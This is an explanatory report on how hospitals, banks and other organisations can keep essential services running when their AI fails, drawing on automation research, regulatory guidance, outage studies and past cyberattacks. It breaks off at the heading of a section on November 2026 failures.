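# How complex systems can keep running when their AI fails, and whether to limit their complexity

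## What it means to run a system without its AI

Hospitals, banks, utilities, factories and offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their daily work. The software sorts alarms, scores loan applications, checks payments for fraud and answers customers, and the people who once did those jobs may have moved to others. When the software stops or starts to go wrong, the organisation needs a fallback, which is another way to keep its service going. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists studied this problem in cockpits, chemical plants and nuclear power stations long before AI arrived, and financial regulators have more recently begun to require firms to plan for it.

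The practical question for anyone who runs a hospital, bank or plant is whether it could run for 72 hours without its AI, this week, with the people on its roster. Staff can improvise for an afternoon, but three days includes nights, handovers and a growing backlog. "This week" excludes training planned for next year, and "on its roster" excludes the vendor's engineers. Many organisations face this question. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites an official survey in which around three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI by late 2024. *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports another survey, in which 88% of hospital executives planned to spend more on AI and analytics for clinical decisions in 2026.

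### Four ways to lose an AI component

The simplest way for a system to lose its AI is an outage, when the AI service stops responding. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Some Grok services were out for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI took about half an hour to fix a routing error that had kept some users out of ChatGPT, then had more errors. Claude's trouble lasted nearly three hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called outages common but three at once unusual. Nobody has shown a common cause, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures in the same window can do much the same harm as a shared one. A firm that planned to send its work to ChatGPT if Claude failed could lose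 both services in either case.

A provider or a government can also withdraw a system that works well. On June 12, 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers, which it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Engineers can't fix a withdrawal, so the customer has no good way to guess how long it will last.

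An AI can also degrade silently, with its output getting worse while the system still appears to work normally. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes and said in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had resolved all of them by April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. These users could run the code they got back to see whether it worked, but most users of AI have no such quick test.

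The hardest loss to notice is when the AI keeps answering but its answers are wrong, because the usual instruments measure only whether an answer came back. Shelby's example is a model that scores credit applications for a lender. When the lender moves into a new group of customers who differ from those in the training data, the model still scores every application on time and every availability chart stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. To catch this, someone has to decide beforehand how much error counts as failure, track the mix of applicants, and compare the scores with what later happens to the loans. That comparison is slow because loans take a long time to go bad.

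Medicine has the same difficulty. Models trained on older patient records lose accuracy as clinical practice changes, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of the field, warns that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. A hospital quality leader quoted in Becker's Hospital Review expects the decline to show up as missed deterioration in patients or unnecessary tests, each of which looks like an ordinary clinical misjudgement on its own.

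Finally, an organisation may switch off an AI it no longer trusts. Amazon did so with an experimental recruiting tool that had learned from a decade of mostly male hires to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts that the company abandoned the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. A deliberate switch-off is the only loss of AI that the organisation can time, so it shows most clearly whether the organisation has a real choice to run without it. Managers who doubt a system but cannot run the service without it have a strong reason to leave it on.

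Frimpong argues that switching a system off does not bring back the human ability it displaced, because skilled staff have left and those who remain have lost unwritten know-how and confidence in their own judgement. The Amazon case can't prove this, as Frimpong acknowledges, because no independent account exists of how recruiters worked after the tool was switched off, and by most reports they had never relied on it alone. The argument rests on older research into automation, which is its strongest support.

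### Real and fictional fallbacks

A fallback usually keeps a service going at a reduced level. The minimum service is the level that must continue while the AI is unavailable. A hospital might decide that emergency admissions, drug rounds and urgent blood results have to go on, and that routine letters can wait. Ordinary staff have to deliver that minimum. These are the people the organisation already employs to run the service, with their normal training. They don't include the specialists who built or installed the system, who may work for another company and will have many customers calling them at once during a large outage.

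Organisations often name "human oversight" as their answer to AI failure. Shelby objects that a human path protects a service only if there are people to staff it, they can still do the work without the AI, and they do it often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise the fallback is fictional, because it exists in documents but lacks the staff, skill or practice to work. The dependency is then irreducible, meaning the service has neither a substitute for the AI nor a workable path without it.

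A fallback can stop being workable without anyone deciding to abandon it. In an example from Shelby, a bank puts an AI assistant in front of its call centre. At first, the staff can handle every call if the assistant fails. After the assistant does well for a year or two, the centre looks overstaffed, and managers cut jobs. Each cut makes sense given the workload in a normal week. At some point, the remaining staff can no longer handle all the calls without the assistant, but the continuity plan still relies on them, and the bank's daily operations don't reveal the problem. An AI-off drill, in which staff run the service with the AI switched off, would reveal it within hours.

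### Why people lose the ability to take over

A loss of staff is easier to see than a loss of skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how skill is lost. It describes process plants and flight decks where a computer handled normal running and a human operator stood by. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate, which left the operator with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mainly watching the machine and taking over when something happened that it could not handle.

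Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but the automation has taken that practice away. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This kind of skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may be a beginner again. Beginners also have trouble reading the instruments. When the temperature swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy.

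Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills available.

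Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment they take over. In manual plants, they would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who answers an alarm has had no time to do so. Something is already wrong by then, so the case is likely to be harder than the routine work the machine now does. The operator needs more skill than before but has had less chance to maintain it. Ironically, the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

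Monitoring a system is no easier than operating it. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which an AI that degrades silently does not do.

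Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a brief paper that reasons from other people's studies of operators and pilots, and it is unclear how far its argument applies to modern office work. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to white-collar jobs in which a person monitors AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. Part of the argument carries over almost unchanged. Bainbridge pointed out that the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Someone approving an agent's output is in a similar position, and if anything a worse one, because the plant computers of 1983 followed rules that an engineer had written down, while a language model has no such rules to check its output against.

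Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply less well to office work, much of which can wait. Bainbridge ended by granting that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A loan officer with rusty skills may do tolerably well given a day, a telephone and a paper file, but an equally rusty reactor operator with a minute to decide will not. So the same loss of practice harms some services far more than others, depending on how hard the system is to understand and how much time it leaves people to act.

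### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around these two properties, starting from a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system affect one another in ways its operators cannot foresee or see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between the parts, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) writes that complexity makes failures interact and coupling makes them cascade.

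Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book of the same name, retells his example of how failures interact. Someone has to get to an interview, but the coffee pot cracks, the car keys get locked inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike. Each mishap is trivial and each had a backup, but together they leave no way to get there. Perrow says the missed interview resulted from how the arrangements fitted together, not from any one of the mishaps.

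Complexity makes a system hard to understand for the staff who must take over. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, operators would have handled any one of them easily, and three of the four had happened before. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident.

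AI can add hidden connections of this sort to an ordinary workplace. When one model drafts the notes, ranks the waiting list and filters the alarms, staff who switch it off may not know which of the lists they still use were shaped by the model, so they can take over its tasks and still be working from its mistakes.

The more tightly coupled a system is, the less time people have to respond when part of it fails. A traveller with thirty minutes between two flights misses the second if the first is late, while one with five hours loses nothing by the same delay. Universities have this kind of slack because, as *Accidents, Normal* observes, they can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can delay or retract a mistaken decision. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's page on the same book, counts many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled.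 A clinic that loses its AI can rebook patients, but a hospital ward mostly can't. As a rough guide, if a failure spreads faster than Bainbridge's fifteen to thirty minutes, people will be taking over a process they do not yet understand. AI that acts without approval leaves even less time because, as Shelby notes, its errors spread at machine speed.

A system with both properties also makes it hard to decide who should be in command. Only the people close to the work can make sense of an odd interaction, which is a reason to let them decide, but a fast failure calls for immediate orders from someone who can see the whole system. *Accidents, Normal* offers no clear solution short of massive redesign.

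Training is still useful in such systems. Perrow applied his theory only to the rare accidents that happen even though everyone has tried hard to be safe. He attributed Chernobyl and Fukushima to management failures that complexity and coupling had aided but not caused. Most losses of an AI will probably be ordinary failures too, which staff can handle if they have practised.

### The choice

An organisation that cannot answer yes to the 72-hour question can pay for people who can take over, or accept that the service stops when the AI stops. Its other option is to limit the system's size, its connections or the share of work it gives to AI, until ordinary staff can run the minimum service. Perrow went further and thought that some systems should not exist at all.

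Letting a system stop when its AI fails can be reasonable. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and inexpensive. For failures that unfold within seconds, she advised installing a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and not building the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A shop can apologise and do without its chatbot for three days, but an intensive care unit cannot close until its model comes back, so it has to pay for staff who can work without the model, limit the system, or do some of each.

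## Mapping where a service depends on AI and setting a minimum service

To plan for running without AI, an organisation first has to know where it uses AI. Shelby sets out a five-step procedure in which the organisation lists the AI each important service uses, rates each component, decides how much disruption the service can bear, makes sure the fallbacks work, and looks for providers that several services depend on. Shelby wrote the procedure for UK financial firms and applies it only to three made-up cases, so it has no track record yet. Most of its parts are older, though, and UK regulators have applied similar rules to ordinary computer failures since 2022. A hospital or a water company could probably follow the steps with few changes.

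### Listing the AI behind each service

The list starts from services, because a list of software doesn't show what would stop if a given program failed. *Operational resilience* (2026), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines an important service as one whose disruption could cause clients intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), gives firms a starting list that includes payments for banks, claims processing for insurers and customer enquiries for all firms.

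Some firms have left services off their lists because they expected competitors to look after their customers during an outage. The FCA's *Operational resilience*, an earlier set of observations, rejects that reasoning. The reasoning is even weaker for AI, because the competitor may have lost the same model.

For each service, the organisation then lists every AI component the service relies on, whether its own staff built it, it came inside a purchased product, or an outside provider runs it. Components inside purchased products are easy to miss, and many of them matter. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms classed as highly material. The 53% was up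 from 35% two years earlier, though the regulators caution that the two surveys had different respondents.

Customers often can't see what such a product contains. APRA (2026) reviewed a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds and found AI inside software platforms and developer tools, where the firms relying on the underlying models couldn't see them. In *APRA's AI letter*, a law firm's guide to that review, Teys and Gordon (2026) advise firms to trace every AI system to the model underneath it. Being unable to do so is itself a gap. Where a supplier won't disclose the model, Teys and Gordon suggest that the firm record how it assessed the risk and why it accepted it.

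The information also tends to be split between departments. Shelby observes that data scientists and model-risk teams usually look after AI, while operations staff look after continuity, and the two rarely share a register. A model can therefore pass every review of its accuracy and fairness without anyone asking what happens when it stops. Maps drawn up by technologists have gaps too. HFW's *FCA publishes insights and observations on operational resilience a year on* reports that the FCA criticised maps that covered technology but left out people and processes, which make up most of a manual fallback.

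A large company may have hundreds of AI tools, but only a few can stop a service if they fail. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, recommends starting with the decisions that have the most serious consequences.

### Rating each dependency

Shelby rates each component on two scales. Criticality is how much the component contributes to an important service, and so how much damage its failure would do. Substitutability is how easily the firm could deliver the service without the component, and it has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back, within the impact tolerance, to a reduced path or one without AI, such as manual work or a rule-based program. It is irreducible if neither is possible. Together, the two ratings put each dependency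 in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurance from the provider, plan an exit, and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the component, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
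| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

Shelby's table leaves out components that are degradable but of low criticality. Tier 4 seems the natural place for them.

The first of Shelby's three examples is a customer assistant whose success tempts managers to cut the call centre behind it. The assistant has high criticality. It is degradable and belongs in Tier 2 while the centre can still take every call, but cutting the centre moves the assistant towards Tier 1.

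The second example is a machine-learning model that monitors payments for suspicious activity, which an older program used to do with fixed rules. The model is degradable as long as the firm can still run the old program. The same model becomes irreducible once the firm retires that program and has no other way to do the job without AI. Shelby suggests keeping a maintained set of rules as a fallback. The rules need maintenance because any that haven't been updated since the model replaced them will be designed for old kinds of fraud.

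In both cases, a decision about something other than the AI changes the tier, and the manager who makes that decision may never have seen the register. APRA requires firms to revise their continuity plans every year and after a material change such as a merger, but a call centre can shrink considerably without a change that large. It would be safer to check the register whenever someone proposes to cut the staff or retire the system that a fallback relies on.

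In Shelby's third example, the customer assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents all depend on a single outside model provider. Each use may look minor by itself, but they all fail together. APRA found some firms in this position, and few had tested a way to leave or replace a critical provider. A firm can see this exposure by sorting its list by provider instead of by service. Sorting this way can also show that the plans for several services rely on the same thirty experienced people. Each plan may work alone, but they can't all work on the day the provider fails. The organisation should add up the staff needed by all the services that share a provider.

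### How the map goes wrong

Some AI never gets onto the list because nobody approved it. APRA found staff using AI tools outside their firms' controls, and some firms relied on written policies or after-the-fact checks when they could have blocked the tools. An analyst who pastes difficult cases into a private chatbot account creates a dependency that is missing from every register. If the organisers of an AI-off drill switch off only the listed systems, the analyst can keep using the chatbot, and the fallback may appear to work when it doesn't. Asking staff which tools they use on an ordinary day, and promising not to punish them for their answers, may uncover more unapproved AI than an audit of purchases.

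A firm can also wrongly believe that it has spread its risk. It might buy a customer assistant from one supplier and a document reader from another, while both suppliers send their requests to the same model. Leach warns that suppliers that look separate may share a model, a cloud or the software that coordinates them. According to DIGIT, the three largest cloud and computing providers held 79% of the relationships that UK firms reported. APRA therefore asks firms to take reasonable steps to list "fourth parties", the suppliers of their suppliers, for any critical operation.

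Another mistake is to count a switch to a different AI model as a fallback without AI. Shelby's tiers make this easy to do, because Tier 2 includes both substitutable services, which can change models, and degradable services, which can return to manual work. A second model helps if only the first provider has an outage. It gave little protection in the overlapping outages of September 3, and it gives none to an organisation that has stopped trusting AI for the task. A degradable service must also reach its reduced path within the impact tolerance, while a substitutable one only has to switch models with "acceptable effort and time", which could mean six weeks of testing.

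A simple fix is to give the register two columns, one for the hours needed to change models and one for who would do the work with no AI at all. A critical service with a blank second column can't pass the 72-hour test, whatever its tier. The law may not require anyone to fill in that column. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on interrupting AI systems, reviews existing continuity rules and finds none that requires the capacity to deliver a service without AI.

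### Deciding how much disruption is too much

The FCA defines impact tolerance as the point beyond which further disruption could cause intolerable harm. Firms must express it as a length of time, along with any other relevant measure. Most have used time alone, and the FCA suggests adding measures such as the types of customer affected or the value of delayed transactions. A four-hour payment outage may only inconvenience most account holders but seriously harm someone completing a house purchase.

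APRA requires firms to set tolerances for how long a disruption lasts, how much data is lost, and the minimum level of service they will maintain during the disruption. The third tolerance corresponds to the minimum service discussed in this section and is the most useful for planning staff.

None of these measures catches an AI that is running but giving wrong answers, so Shelby extends the tolerance to cover errors. The firm sets an error limit, regularly tests the model on cases with known answers, and switches to the same fallback it would use in an outage if the model exceeds the limit. For example, a hypothetical lender might decide that loan decisions can stop for two days, and that the model has failed if it misjudges more than 5 of 200 test applications.

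Shelby concedes that a gradual decline is much harder to monitor when the model belongs to an outside provider, who may change it without notice. The firm can still send the model test cases with known answers and check the replies, but this catches only the kinds of error that the cases cover. Contracts could require notice of changes. Teys and Gordon report that clients often complain that the major providers of language models refuse to negotiate such terms, but advise pressing for them anyway. Leach recommends that firms evaluate a provider's change to a model as they would a change to their own live systems.

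The tolerance also has to allow for what happens after the AI returns. Leach argues that a system has not recovered until someone has validated its behaviour, so the disruption can last longer than the outage. The FCA says firms usually have to clear the backlog before they can avoid intolerable harm, so they commonly aim to restore a system well within the impact tolerance.

### Setting the minimum and counting the staff

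To set a minimum service, the organisation sorts its work by what happens if a case has to wait. The minimum covers the cases that can't safely wait until the AI is back and the backlog has cleared. *The Law of Stop* gives examples such as having enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies, and proposes that each sector's rules set the level. Under APRA's guide, the firm then works out the fewest people and other resources it needs to deliver the minimum service.

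Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a day (*a*), of which 3,000 are urgent (*u*), and its AI does most of the work. There are 100 staff on duty (*n*), and each can do 20 cases a day by hand (*h*). The AI is out for three days (*T*), and once it returns the office can handle 12,000 cases a day (*c*). The letters in parentheses stand for these quantities in the formulas below.

| Quantity | Formula | Result in the example |
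|---|---|---|
| Manual capacity per day | *n* × *h* | 100 × 20 = 2,000 cases |
| Staff needed for the minimum service | *u* ÷ *h* | 3,000 ÷ 20 = 150 people |
| Urgent cases left undone each day | *u* − (*n* × *h*) | 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 cases |
| Cases waiting when the AI returns | *T* × (*a* − *n* × *h*) | 3 × 8,000 = 24,000 cases |
| Days needed to clear them | cases waiting ÷ (*c* − *a*) | 24,000 ÷ 2,000 = 12 days |

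The office is fifty people short, so a third of each day's urgent cases go undone even if everyone ignores routine work. The calculation also shows when staff cuts turn a degradable dependency into an irreducible one. If this office once had 160 people on duty, it could then deliver its minimum service by hand, and a cut to 140 would have made that impossible.

Hiring is only one way to close the gap. The office could train people from other departments to step in. It could review the 3,000 urgent cases and postpone 1,000 of them if they can wait. Or it could shorten the manual procedure, with simpler forms and fewer checks, until each person can do 30 cases a day and 100 people are enough.

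The figure of 150 is still probably too low. It counts only the people at work on a given day. If the service runs seven days a week and each person works five, the roster needs 210 people, plus cover for illness and leave. The rate of 20 cases a day also has to be measured with staff working without the AI. Their usual rate with its help would be far too high, and people who have lost practice will be slower than they remember.

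The minimum service also needs people to find the urgent cases. Galletti and Goldman observe in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* that banks often put AI where large volumes of work are filtered, scored or ranked before staff see them. Without AI, the office has 10,000 unsorted cases every morning. If a person needs one minute to judge whether a case is urgent, sorting takes about 167 hours a day, or a full day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The minimum service then needs 171 people on duty. A crude rule that needs no AI, such as putting certain customers or amounts first, could save much of that time, though it would cause some mistakes.

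A large organisation may handle too many interactions for a full manual fallback. Galletti and Goldman report that Bank of America's virtual assistant, Erica, handles more than 58 million a month. If only one in a hundred needed a person, and each person could deal with 50 a day, the bank would need almost 400 people on duty every day for Erica alone. Those two rates are guesses, but a bank could substitute its own to check quickly whether its plan is possible. Teys and Gordon similarly propose checking whether existing staff, with documented procedures, can go back to manual work within 48 hours.

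### How the backlog grows and clears

Three days without AI disrupt the office for fifteen days, because the backlog of 24,000 cases takes another twelve to clear. Having enough staff for the minimum service makes little difference to this. With 150 people on duty, all the urgent cases get done, but 21,000 routine ones still pile up and take ten and a half days to clear. Spare capacity once the AI is back shortens the recovery more. If the restored office could handle 14,000 cases a day instead of 12,000, it would clear the 24,000 cases in six days. If it could handle only 10,000, the backlog would never clear, because new cases would use all its capacity.

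An organisation can also work backwards from *D*, the longest total disruption it can accept, counting both the outage and the time to clear the backlog. The longest outage it can accept is then *D* × (*c* − *a*) ÷ (*c* − *n* × *h*). An office that must be back to normal within ten days can accept an outage of 10 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or two days. It needs the other eight days to clear the backlog, so a plan that says only "ten days" could be misread as allowing a much longer outage.

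These formulas assume that cases arrive at a steady rate and that routine cases stay routine. Customers who get no answer may call again, which raises the number arriving, and a routine request can become urgent after a week in a queue. Staff may also be tired and slower by the third day. A careful planner would recalculate with more arrivals, more urgent cases and slower staff.

When an AI makes errors before anyone notices the fault, staff also have to redo the cases it got wrong. Suppose the office's AI was faulty for ten days and got 5% of its 100,000 cases wrong. Redoing those 5,000 cases would add two and a half days at the office's spare capacity of 2,000 a day, provided staff know which cases they are. Leach recommends keeping records that trace each action to the model, instructions and data behind it, which can narrow the search. Without such records, the office may have to recheck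 all 100,000 cases, which would take fifty days at the same rate.

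## What happened when organisations lost their AI or their computers

An organisation can calculate how many people it would need without its AI, but only by guessing how fast they would work. Past losses offer some evidence. Losses of AI have mostly been short or partial, and researchers have measured their effects mainly on programmers, whose work leaves public records. Losses of ordinary computers have been longer and more severe, and some forced staff to run power grids, factories and hospitals by hand.

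### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. Programmers in Italy had suddenly lost a tool that programmers in nearby countries kept, so economists could compare the two groups. They used records from GitHub, a website that stores programmers' code and time-stamps every public change.

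*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found a sharp but brief drop in output after the loss of ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found that novices did better without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for four months and found a modest loss.

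| Study | Users | Period of the ban studied | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two business days | Whether a user released a finished version of a program that day | About 50% less likely, but only among users who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | Whether a user did any productive work on the site that day, and how often project owners accepted it | Novices about 10% more likely to be active for two days; experienced users did slightly less routine work |
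| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | New projects, code changes and proposed changes | 6.4% lower without ChatGPT |

On a typical day, only about 2.4% of the users who listed an organisation published a release. The 50% figure means that this share roughly halved for two days. The same users' total activity on the site did not measurably change, so they seem to have kept working and put off publishing. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that these users had lost time looking for ways around the ban, since Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose on the same days.

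The 2024 paper counted any productive activity and no longer found the large drop. Experienced users' overall output held steady, though they resolved slightly fewer routine problems. Novices became more active, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think novices may have been losing time because they were slow to detect and fix faulty code from ChatGPT.

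Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for novices, whose output benefited most from access to ChatGPT. They attribute the disagreement to time, because software goes through repeated rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback, and four days may be too few for the loss to show. Both findings could be right if novices who lose ChatGPT work faster for a few days because they avoid its bad answers, then get stuck on problems it would have helped them solve, but neither study tests this.

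The 6.4% is the most useful of these numbers for planning for a loss of AI that lasts weeks. It probably understates what losing all AI would do to people who rely on it, because it is an average over all the developers, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them had, the effect per user would have been about 26%. Developers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. And the ban came less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, which was too soon for many people to have forgotten how to program without it.

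### Outages of AI services

Short outages are now routine. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services from January 2025 to October 2026. The registry includes 709 disruptions at AI model companies that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, with an average of about 3.6 hours. Anthropic had 303 of these, or roughly three a week, and OpenAI had 175, or roughly two a week. At least one of the 17 model companies was having such a disruption about one hour in seven. The companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports.

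Wu used the registry to study programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read. Ethereum records when operators publish new trading programs and when existing programs trade, so Wu could tell whether an AI outage disrupted the building of software, the running of it, or both.

Operators published about a third fewer new trading programs during hours when OpenAI was disrupted. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 52% fewer. After an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, about a third fewer operators than usual published a program that day, and the same was true two days later. Activity seemed to rebound on the third day, but the four-day total was still about 15% below normal. The same operators published their usual number of programs for other purposes, so a general internet fault probably did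 not cause the drop.

The outages barely affected the trading programs that were already running. Arbitrage, which profits from small price differences between markets, continued at 99% of its usual rate. Programs that win these trades decide within milliseconds, while a call to a language model takes several seconds, so the model can't be part of the decision. One kind of trade, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, was less common during outages. But the dips didn't consistently line up with the start and end of the outages, and Wu doesn't explain them.

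These traders used AI to build their tools but not to run them, which is much safer. A hospital can go a day without the AI that drafts next month's staff rota with little harm, but if AI sorts patients as they arrive, the hospital needs a replacement within minutes. The outages Wu studied lasted a day at most, so we can't tell from them how long a trading program would stay useful if its owner could no longer update it.

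People can also keep some of what they gained from an AI after it stops working. Wu cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. This suggests that they had learned some of the assistant's methods. The result is encouraging for call centres, but it provides little evidence about tasks that the AI does alone.

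### Four days without language models

None of this research shows how people felt or what they did when a familiar tool was gone. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

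Participants took longer over their work than they had expected, and some worked overtime. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing emails written in English to a professor. Some abandoned tasks or put them off until the four-day study ended. In an office with deadlines, those postponed tasks would add to the backlog.

Asking colleagues for help felt like imposing on them, but some participants found it more useful than asking a chatbot. Several said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

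The study was small, six of the ten participants were students, and everyone knew they would get the tools back. A real loss could be harder, because people couldn't choose when it happened. One undergraduate said she would not have taken part with a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

### Losing a model at short notice

Customers had at most a few hours' notice when Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive barring access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that Anthropic found it impractical to screen customers by nationality and so switched the models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script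 calling Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. Willison's script received an error message that named an older model, Opus 4.8, as the replacement. The service didn't switch requests to it automatically, so a program set to call Fable 5 would have failed until someone changed the setting, unless its owner had programmed a fallback. Changing the setting takes minutes, but checking that the older model does the job well enough can take much longer.

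Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days, so few organisations can have built an essential service around it. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes a British member of parliament who said that UK hospitals had been piloting it. A pilot usually runs alongside the old way of working, so losing it causes less disruption. The same directive a year after the launch, or one covering all of a provider's models, would have been a much harder test of whether organisations could cope.

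The overlapping chatbot outages of September 3, 2026 briefly tested the loss of several providers at once. Backspace's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), issued by a company that sells telephone and internet services to businesses, reports that ChatGPT was disrupted for just over two hours. That is shorter than the average in Wu's registry. There is little evidence of how businesses that relied on the chatbots coped.

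### Running by hand after a cyberattack

None of these losses of AI forced an organisation to run an essential service by hand for days. Cyberattacks on ordinary computers have done so several times.

On December 23, 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand.

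Power was back within about six hours, according to the investigation that Lee, Assante and Conway published in 2016 for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the US grid industry. The computers took far longer to restore. Wired reported more than two months later that the control centres were still not fully working and staff were still operating breakers by hand. The manual recovery, which later inspired a US law, restored full service to customers but required months of extra labour. No reliable figure for the total cost seems to exist.

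Ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro on March 19, 2019. The BBC reported that the attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. Hydro refused to pay. Staff switched to pen and paper, and in some places retired workers came back to help run machines the old way.

The effect on production depended on the kind of work. Hydro's power plants ran normally, and its smelters kept going with more manual labour. Output from the division that shapes aluminium to customers' orders fell to about half its normal level in the first days. A week after the attack, most of that division was back to 70–80%, but its building-products unit was still producing almost nothing. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but a factory that works to order needs to know what each customer wants, and that information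 was on the locked computers. The attack cost Hydro about $70 million, and recovery took weeks.

Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), lost its computers for much longer. It shut down all its systems on May 14, 2021 to contain a ransomware attack. Hospitals went back to paper records, and staff carried test results by hand. Emergency departments stayed open with delays, but appointments in some parts of the service fell by about 80%. On the morning of the attack, the Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, in effect set a minimum service by cancelling outpatient visits except for urgent cases and women at least 36 weeks pregnant.

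The attackers handed over a decryption key after six days, without payment, but the HSE did not finish restoring its servers until September 21. That took more than four months, over forty times as long as the 72 hours in the test at the start. The consultancy PwC, which reviewed the attack for the HSE, found that the HSE had almost no documented plans for recovering from an attack on this scale. The HSE's chief executive put the immediate cost at about €100 million, not counting a much larger bill for replacing old systems.

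### Two failures in November 2026

Attackers caused the damage in Ukraine, Norway and Ireland. In November 2026, two large systems failed on consecutive days without one.

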